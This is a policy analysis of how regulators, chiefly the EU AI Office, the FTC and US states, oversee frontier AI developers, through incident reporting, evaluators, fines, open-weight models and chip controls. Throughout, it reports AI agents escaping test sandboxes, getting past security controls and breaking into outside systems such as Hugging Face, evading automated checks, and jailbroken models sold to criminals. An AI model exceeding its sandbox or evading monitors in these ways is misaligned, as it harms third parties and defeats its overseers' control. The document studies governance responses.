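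On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The report's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On the record, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law. A case about risk assessment would let the Commission focus on what the companies did before the escapes, but the Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the models involved.

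### Incident reports and their deadlines

Regulators learn about unreleased models mainly through incident reports. The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", and New York will allow 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

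The table shows when reports would have been due if all these rules had applied to the incidents in July. Each deadline runs from the day the company understood what had happened, which was 20 July for OpenAI and 24 July for Anthropic. New York's deadline is hypothetical because its law takes effect in 2027.

| | OpenAI (break-in from 11 July) | Anthropic (first break-in in April) |
|---|---|---|
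| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 27 July |
| Code, 5 days | 25 July | 29 July |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 8 August |
| Company went public | 21 July | 30 July |

OpenAI published the news before any of the deadlines, and Anthropic did so before California's. The longest delays, nine days for OpenAI and at least 12 weeks for Anthropic's earliest incident, came before the companies understood what had happened. A shorter deadline would not reduce these delays, and it may lead companies to file reports before they know much.

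The American laws might not have required a report. New York and Illinois share SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did bypass its controls, but they may just have used every available means to finish their task. It is even harder to show that one break-in with limited damage materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

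A company may need weeks of investigation to decide whether its model was deceptive, yet regulators want reports partly to prompt such investigations. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or expose a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the escape its staff saw in late May. Even with California's 15-day deadline, the state would have heard about it by mid-June, nearly a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

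The reports would also need more detail, since the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. To judge the Hugging Face case, an official would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the company had told the agents to do, how the models differed from public versions and whether anything similar had happened before. A company can't answer all of that in three days during an emergency, but it could send a brief notice first and a full report later, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

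The German wiki case also shows a weakness in incident reporting. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission won't say when. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so it isn't clear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any. OpenAI's own monitoring also missed the takeover, and companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. According to Bot Mutiny, the independent scientists who advise the AI Office have warned that many incidents may go unreported.

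In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules for compulsory reporting could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily and leave everyone less informed. Anthropic's search partly supports this, because no law required it and a company that fears a fine has less reason to look. But under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most get the most scrutiny. A law could require regular searches of test records and treat promptly reported findings more leniently, so that companies would gain nothing by not looking.

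### Whistleblowers and quarterly summaries

About six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI had already seen models reaching the internet, so someone inside the company could have warned a regulator then. Regulators could not have learned of the problem sooner from any other source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

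California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give monthly updates on their response. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety researcher, but perhaps not an engineer who maintains the test machines and notices strange traffic. New York's law has no equivalent protection. In the EU, the Commission has set up confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

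An employee who saw the May escape would still have had to recognise that it mattered to a regulator and risk their career to report it. The staff who handled the June alert thought the test could go on, so they had no reason to call anyone. Whistleblowing would not have helped at Anthropic either, because nobody there knew about the open internet connection until the review began in late July.

Summaries of internal use don't require anyone to take that risk, but they are slow. If the reporting periods are calendar quarters, OpenAI's May escape could have appeared in California's summary for April to June, which would have arrived in July at the earliest, perhaps after the break-in. The summary covering July would have arrived in October. Anthropic's April incident would have been missing from the April to June summary because the company had not yet found it.

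The summaries are more useful for showing how a company's practice changes over time. A state could see that a developer had begun testing more capable models without safeguards, and ask how it contained them. To do that well, it would need the test results behind the summary. Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws for limiting how this information can be shared, since the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security.

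### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator doesn't have to wait for a report. Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have a similar role.

An evaluator at OpenAI with access to security alerts could have learned of the May escape within days and of the June alert within hours. The evaluator could then have asked why the test was still running and told the regulator two weeks before the break-in. Human observers may also be harder to evade than software. The Next Web reported that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents got past automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding people.

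At Anthropic, an evaluator would have had to find a problem that neither the company nor its contractor knew about. Reading transcripts at random would probably not have revealed it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into a real system. An evaluator who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

A targeted search worked much better. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of its review and had identified all three incidents by the second. An evaluator who could order such a search every month would probably have uncovered the April incident by the end of May. Checking the network connection before the test began would have been even simpler and could have prevented the incident.

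Continuous monitoring is harder than searching old records. Küsters points out that investigators can recognise a model's bad behaviour in a single transcript afterwards, but an alarm running on millions of transcripts may produce too many false alerts to be useful. Evaluators would therefore have to concentrate on the riskiest work, such as hacking tests with safeguards turned off.

So far, outside examiners have mostly started work after the damage was done. METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts from its incidents and some access to the models. These reviews can establish what went wrong, but the company decides whether to invite the reviewers. Küsters suggests following the example of aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.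 The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents uninvited, but it did so only in October, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.

Keeping one evaluator on duty at a company at all times would take about five people, because they would have to cover 168 hours a week and allow for leave and training. Doing this at five frontier companies would take 25 people. The EU announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office in July, according to Fortune (2026), and they have many other duties. Covering only office hours would take fewer people, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going over a weekend.

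Evaluators would also see trade secrets and security weaknesses, so companies have good reason to want strict confidentiality rules and background checks. Evaluators who spend years beside a company's staff may start to share its view of acceptable risk. Moving them between companies every year or two would help, as would paying them from public funds and having them report directly to the regulator.

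It is harder to decide whether evaluators should be able to stop a test. If they can only raise concerns, a company under pressure to launch may overrule them, and their warnings may have no more effect than OpenAI's June alert. If they can stop any work, they end up running part of the company. A reasonable compromise would let an evaluator pause a test for a day or two when a model may have reached outside systems, while the regulator decides what to do. The company would lose little time if the alarm proved false.

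## Investigating and penalising developers

The AI Office has no evaluators inside companies, so it has to ask developers for most of the information it wants. Until August 2026, they could refuse without risking a fine. The Commission can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines, and it normally escalates in that order.

| Step | What the Commission can ask for | What the company risks |
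|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Explanations and voluntary documents | A formal investigation |
| Simple request (Article 91) | Documents and information | A fine for a misleading answer, or a stronger request if it doesn't answer |
| Formal demand after silence | The same information | A fine for a misleading answer or for silence |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model | A fine for refusing access |
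| Measures (Article 93) | Changes to the model, or its withdrawal | A fine for not complying |

Suppose a developer states in its Model Report that its filters stop 99% of requests for help with hacking, and concludes that the risk from criminals, such as a gang that attacks hospitals, is acceptable. A firm that builds products on the model then finds that its customers can get past the filters by rewording their requests. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such firms report suspected breaches of a developer's duties.

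### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office would first discuss the complaint with the developer in a technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases they don't resolve. Dialogue works well for an honest mistake because the developer can explain its tests and repair the filters within days. But the public doesn't hear about the talks, and the developer faces no specific penalty for a vague answer.

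*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for the answer. In the example, the Commission would ask for the test results behind the 99% figure and the exact prompts the developer tried.

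The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff during investigations, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026). However, the Act's article on fines doesn't list refusing an interview as grounds for a fine.

Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but must not give a misleading answer, while a formal decision obliges it to reply. The company can also challenge a formal decision in court, but generally not a simple request.

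Article 91 requires companies to supply the information without making this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request. But in practice, the Commission seems to be following the two-step approach from competition law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a new request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company then risks a fine for not replying. A developer with something to hide may therefore gain a few weeks by ignoring the first request.

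### Testing the model

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that the company's answers were inadequate.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out how much access the European Commission can have to a developer's model. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't provide a version too slow to test.

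In the example, evaluators could test what the model can do with the filters off, then switch the filters back on and try to get past them. If they succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the 99% figure might still be accurate for a test that used only crude requests, but it would be poor evidence that the filters can stop a determined gang.

The Commission can order the developer to disable any logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train the model to pass them. But logs also help to catch a dishonest evaluator, so the Commission would need secure records of its own. The weights are even more sensitive, and a copy in Brussels would give thieves another target. Attackers disrupted the Commission's systems in October 2026. It would usually be safer to examine the weights on the developer's computers, which the regulation allows.

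Independent experts can do the testing for the Commission, which must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This guards against biased examiners, but Lawfare notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some of them have already worked with the companies, such as the evaluation group METR, which has studied OpenAI's agents. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission has to decide whether they are too close.

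### Orders, commitments and the right to reply

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a developer to meet its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it couldn't order better filters based on a complaint alone. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably object if the Commission withdrew a model when better filters would be enough. Even after a withdrawal, a gang outside the EU could go on using the model against European hospitals.

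A developer of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments, such as giving only vetted security firms access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. The Commission can make these commitments binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases. This solves the problem faster than a contested case, but nobody decides whether the company broke the law. If OpenAI and Anthropic settled the cases over their escaped models this way, other developers still wouldn't know how far the Act's testing exemption extends.

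The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. This power is the closest the EU comes to the American proposals for blocking a release.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the regulation had to stay within the remit of the AI Act and objected to the interim measures in the draft. The objection has some merit, because the regulation is based on the Act's provisions on evaluations and fining procedures, not on its provisions for withdrawing models. The Commission kept the interim measures, and the first company to face one will probably challenge it in court on the same grounds.

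Article 94 gives companies the same procedural rights that other businesses have under EU market surveillance rules. Before issuing an ordinary order, the Commission must give the company at least ten working days to comment. It can skip this step in an emergency, but must then hear the company as soon as possible.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. At the permitted 4,700 characters a page, that is about 39,000 words, and annexes of evidence don't count towards the limit. CCIA Europe considered the page limit too rigid for complex technical cases. The company may also see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, apart from the authorities' internal papers.

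The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This review slows a case down, but it also makes it harder for the Commission to use a fine to punish a company for its politics.

The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. A slow investigation is therefore unlikely to run out of time, but the company may have replaced the model long before the case ends.

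### The first requests and what followed

The Commission sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. On 1 September, it confirmed that more than 30 companies had received them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies. They are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

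Accounts of the requests differ partly because the requests covered both safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv reported that the copyright questions had gone to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

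The Commission's safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. Some providers received no request because the AI Office was already in close contact with them, so the lack of a request does not show that the Office is satisfied with a company or has overlooked it.

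On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of questions about the containment failures. According to Uuk, the second round also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies' second replies arrived on 24 November, four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

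The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to the report that Stanciuc relayed. This would be the first step towards a possible fine. The Commission can ask further questions or test a model without opening proceedings.

Cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, give some idea of how long an AI case might take. The Act's main duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months. But none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare. At that pace, an AI case opened in January 2027 would not produce a fine before 2028.

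A coalition of researchers and civil-society organisations had urged the Commission to use its powers early. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that one of them, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also faces pressure not to penalise American companies. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

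### How large a fine can be

*Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules, mishandling an information request, refusing access to a model and ignoring an ordered measure. (The official text has no lower cap for failures to provide information or access, although Lawfare gives one of 1% of turnover.) To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It could therefore fine the developer in the example for carelessly overstating how well its filters worked, but not for a mistake that a careful company could have made.

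maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 15 million ÷ 0.03 = 500 million.

| Turnover in the preceding year | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

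A fine could in theory take most of a small developer's revenue for a year, but it must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice. Lawfare estimates that 3% of annual turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. This assumes that a parent company's turnover counts, which Article 101 doesn't specify.

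Because the cap is based on the preceding year's turnover, it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Four quarters at the earlier rate would total $5.6 billion, a rough estimate of its 2025 revenue. A fine decided in 2026 could then be at most about $168 million, less than the roughly $185 million Anthropic took in per day in the third quarter of that year.

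If the Commission waited until 2027, the cap would be much higher. Anthropic's quarterly growth rates imply revenue of about $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $12 billion in the second. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for the year would be about $50 billion and the cap about $1.5 billion, nine times as much for the same breach. This would give the Commission a reason to delay its decision until the new year. Basing the cap on the most recent four quarters would largely remove that incentive.

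California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The state would have to prove about 1,500 violations at the maximum penalty to match a $1.5 billion European fine. A lawsuit could still hurt a company by exposing embarrassing documents, but the penalty alone would hardly affect its decisions.

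Suppose, for instance, that better filters would delay a launch by 30 days, and that the new model would add 10% to a company's sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the delay would cost about $550 million in revenue. A $168 million fine would cost less than the delay, even if the company were sure to receive it. A $1.5 billion fine would outweigh the lost revenue if the company thought it had more than about a 37% chance of receiving it. A lower chance might be enough, because the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. But even a high cap on fines would do little to deter a company that expects no investigation.

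Being forced to withdraw its models could cost the company more than a fine. If a fifth of its sales came from the EU, withdrawing all its models there for a month would cost it about $1.1 billion in revenue, and the loss would grow until the company complied. The threat is harder to carry out because European customers would lose access to the models.

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but doesn't clearly give the Commission power to impose them. A company that refuses access to a model might therefore face a single fine months later instead of daily penalties.

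### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people.

The 38 extra posts announced in July are less certain. McNeil described them as a new team that would begin monitoring companies, but Soares said they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

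Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office had 145 staff in total, but many of them do other work, and its safety and compliance teams together had 72. Adding all 38 new posts to those teams would bring them to 110, which is 50 short of the recommended minimum.

The Code's lead drafters assumed that there are 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk. If so, 36 evaluators would mean two to seven per provider, and they would have to cover all four of the Code's listed risks. With 160 supervisors, there would be 11 to 32 per provider.

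Slow questioning is one sign of understaffing. The Commission did not ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents until October. A lack of staff did not cause all of that delay, since the Commission's powers began in August and it first looked at documents the companies had volunteered. But if such delays continue now that the Office has its powers, understaffing will be a more likely cause.

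An understaffed regulator may also rely too much on what companies tell it. In an open letter, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, the letter called for enough capacity to check claims about matters such as compute use and test results.

Checking even a sample of test results takes a lot of work. Suppose a developer reports 50 results and three are wrong. If the AI Office repeats five tests chosen at random, it has about a 28% chance of finding at least one wrong result. If it repeats 20, the chance rises to 79%. If the Office has time for only five, it would usually miss the problem, and companies would soon realise this.

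Having enough evaluators doesn't help if they can't get access to the models. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before the office's powers took effect. The Commission can now demand access and fine a company that refuses, so further delays would be harder to excuse.

The AI Office can make better use of its staff by concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models, as SaferAI's Touzet recommended. It can also draw on the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission can appoint as evaluators without a separate selection procedure. But the Office still needs permanent staff to decide which models to test and whether the results justify an order.

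### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating frontier developers under general consumer law. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, as Axios reported.

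The FTC can act against deceptive practices, which are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Neither test depends on training compute or on whether a company has released its model. The FTC can therefore investigate a failed internal test without first deciding whether the model has been released on the market, which is a difficult question for the Commission.

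But the FTC has to show that the failure affected consumers. The Hugging Face break-in directly harmed another company, so the FTC might have to show that it also put users at risk, or that OpenAI had misled customers about its precautions. A developer that makes detailed safety promises is easier to accuse of deception than one that makes none. State laws that require companies to publish their safety frameworks help by giving the FTC written promises to check.

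These tests are so broad that companies can't look up in advance which containment level or filters would count as fair. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models, according to Axios.

The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and can obtain penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

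If the developer in the example had advertised its 99% figure to American customers, the FTC could order it to stop making a misleading claim. The developer could comply by deleting the figure from its website without changing the filters. To require better filters, the FTC would probably have to show that selling the model with such weak ones was itself unfair to consumers.

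## Reaching open-weight models, foreign developers and computing power

Orders and fines work on a company that a regulator can reach and that still controls its model. Suppose the developer with the weak filters had published its weights before the Commission told it to withdraw the model. It could delete the files from its website and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but the hospital gang would keep its copy. A developer with no customers or assets in Europe might ignore the order.

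### After the weights are public

Most safeguards on a hosted model, such as filters, logs and account bans, run on the developer's computers and are separate from the model's weights, so they don't apply when someone runs the model elsewhere. The model's training to refuse harmful requests stays in the weights, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that users can often reverse it easily. The testers rarely had to do so. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, it complied after they asked again a few times.

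Reversing a model's training to refuse harmful requests also takes far too little compute to trigger the AI Act's duties for model providers. The model in the earlier example has 200 billion active parameters and took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training it on another 10 million tokens, in which it complies with harmful requests, would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the person doing this would become a provider only if they used more than a third of the original compute, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over 600,000 times as much. Criminal law would still apply to what that person does with the model.

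An order to withdraw an open model still reduces access to it. The weights of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Few people own a computer that can run it, so many rent access from a hosting company, which can stop offering the model. But a well-funded gang needs only one server to run its own copy, because eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each can hold 2.3 terabytes.

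### What the AI Act asks of open and foreign developers

The Act requires only a copyright policy and a training summary for free and open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk. If they do, their developers have the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act doesn't ban publishing weights, but an honest risk assessment would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and on that assumption some models would be too dangerous to publish.

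An open-weight model counts as free and open-source only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission's guidelines rule out terms such as a ban on commercial use. Kimi K3 came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so Moonshot may not qualify for the exemptions even if the model poses no systemic risk.

The Act also covers providers outside the EU. Article 54 requires them to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the Office why. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the duty to appoint a representative too.

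A representative gives the Office a point of contact, but Article 101 allows fines only on the provider. The Commission's real leverage is its ability to restrict access to the European market. Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, has large European businesses against which a fine could be enforced. Moonshot has less to lose, though it sells access to its models through apps and an API.

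A developer can also exclude the EU in its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The regulator can then hold that company responsible, but it may be a small firm that had no part in training the model and can't explain how it works.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay before open models catch up with closed ones is the time defenders have to prepare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay by finding, for each open model, the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index of abilities. AISI made a similar comparison for hacking alone, using short tasks and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI repeated the comparison on new ranges in *Kimi K3.1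 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| General abilities (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber ranges (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
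| New cyber ranges (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The lag grows between releases. By 3 December, a month after its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Laboratories may also have had models this good before the public did, which would make the true lag longer.

Open models have stayed further behind in hacking than in general ability. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. The gap narrowed to between 4 and 7 months by July 2026 and has stayed about the same since. Writing for Epoch AI, Barry reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

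A steady gap between open and closed models can still be dangerous when the frontier moves fast. In the spring of 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and in July the institute couldn't say whether open models would repeat them. By November, anyone could download a model at the level of June's closed frontier. The test ranges are easier than a well-defended network because no one is fighting back, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished the hardest one.

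### Attackers with cheap models

In late September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not yet increased to match, and a rise was still only a forecast, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in attacks since September.

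The attackers use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a model search a network, try an attack, learn from the failure and try again. Security teams first built them to test their own defences. The best known is currently Artex, which was reportedly used in the October attack on the European Commission. Martin adds that the FBI has warned of both criminals and state-sponsored groups using it. The frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can easily detect them, though later versions may be stealthier.

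Attackers need a model to run a framework, and they get one from open weights or illegal resellers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had already reported in July that underground markets were selling custom models and models jailbroken to bypass their safeguards.

A model's price matters because attackers can run it repeatedly. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Opus, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

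It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from open models, because the NCSC didn't give the share of attacks that used them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, which fits the timing of the rise, but the frameworks were spreading in the same months. The weaknesses were also familiar, and older models could probably have found many of them. Limits on the newest open models might therefore have prevented few of the attacks so far, but they would matter more for the harder attacks that stronger models make possible.

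### Moonshot's experiment with training data

If safeguards don't survive publication, a developer can try to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after noticing that the model was getting better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

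Moonshot then compared versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

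The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That sounds like a lot, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would succeed about 43% of the time on each try, and would need between four and five tries to do as well as the other version does in three. (Some tasks may be beyond it however often it tries, so the real handicap is probably larger.)

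A law that required every developer to remove such data would therefore reduce hacking ability modestly. It couldn't return models to the level of Kimi K3, because much of the skill comes from learning to write software. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training rather than a new model built from scratch. That training raised the score from 33.3% to 81%, even though Moonshot had removed the security material. A capable group could also train the published weights on security material from the internet and recover some of the lost ability.

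The rule would also be hard to enforce. An inspector would have to search trillions of tokens for prohibited material and argue with the company about whether a lesson on memory errors is security content or ordinary programming. Removal might work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and a coding assistant doesn't need it.

It would make more sense to regulate the result. A developer planning to publish weights could measure what the model can do after a skilled team has tried to restore its dangerous abilities, and report the score with and without the removed data, as Moonshot did. The regulator could then limit how much dangerous ability may remain and let the developer choose how to meet that limit.

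### Chips and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules on which chips need a licence several times. Chipmakers, server makers and distributors must find out who the buyer is and apply to the Commerce Department for a licence where the rules require one. The controls make it harder for Chinese developers to build large clusters for training models and serving millions of customers.

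Buyers usually evade the export controls by purchasing through a company in a third country, which ships the machines on. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang.

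The testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, since Nvidia has a strong incentive to deny it, but it doesn't show how many chips get through. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was more specific, alleging that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips and had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

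Even a small leak in export controls can supply enough chips for a developer that follows the frontier. By the earlier arithmetic, 2,000 chips (250 servers of eight), each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40% of top speed, could train a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) in about 48 days. The same chips would need almost a year to train the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model. Export controls therefore slow a company trying to take the lead more than one trying only to catch up.

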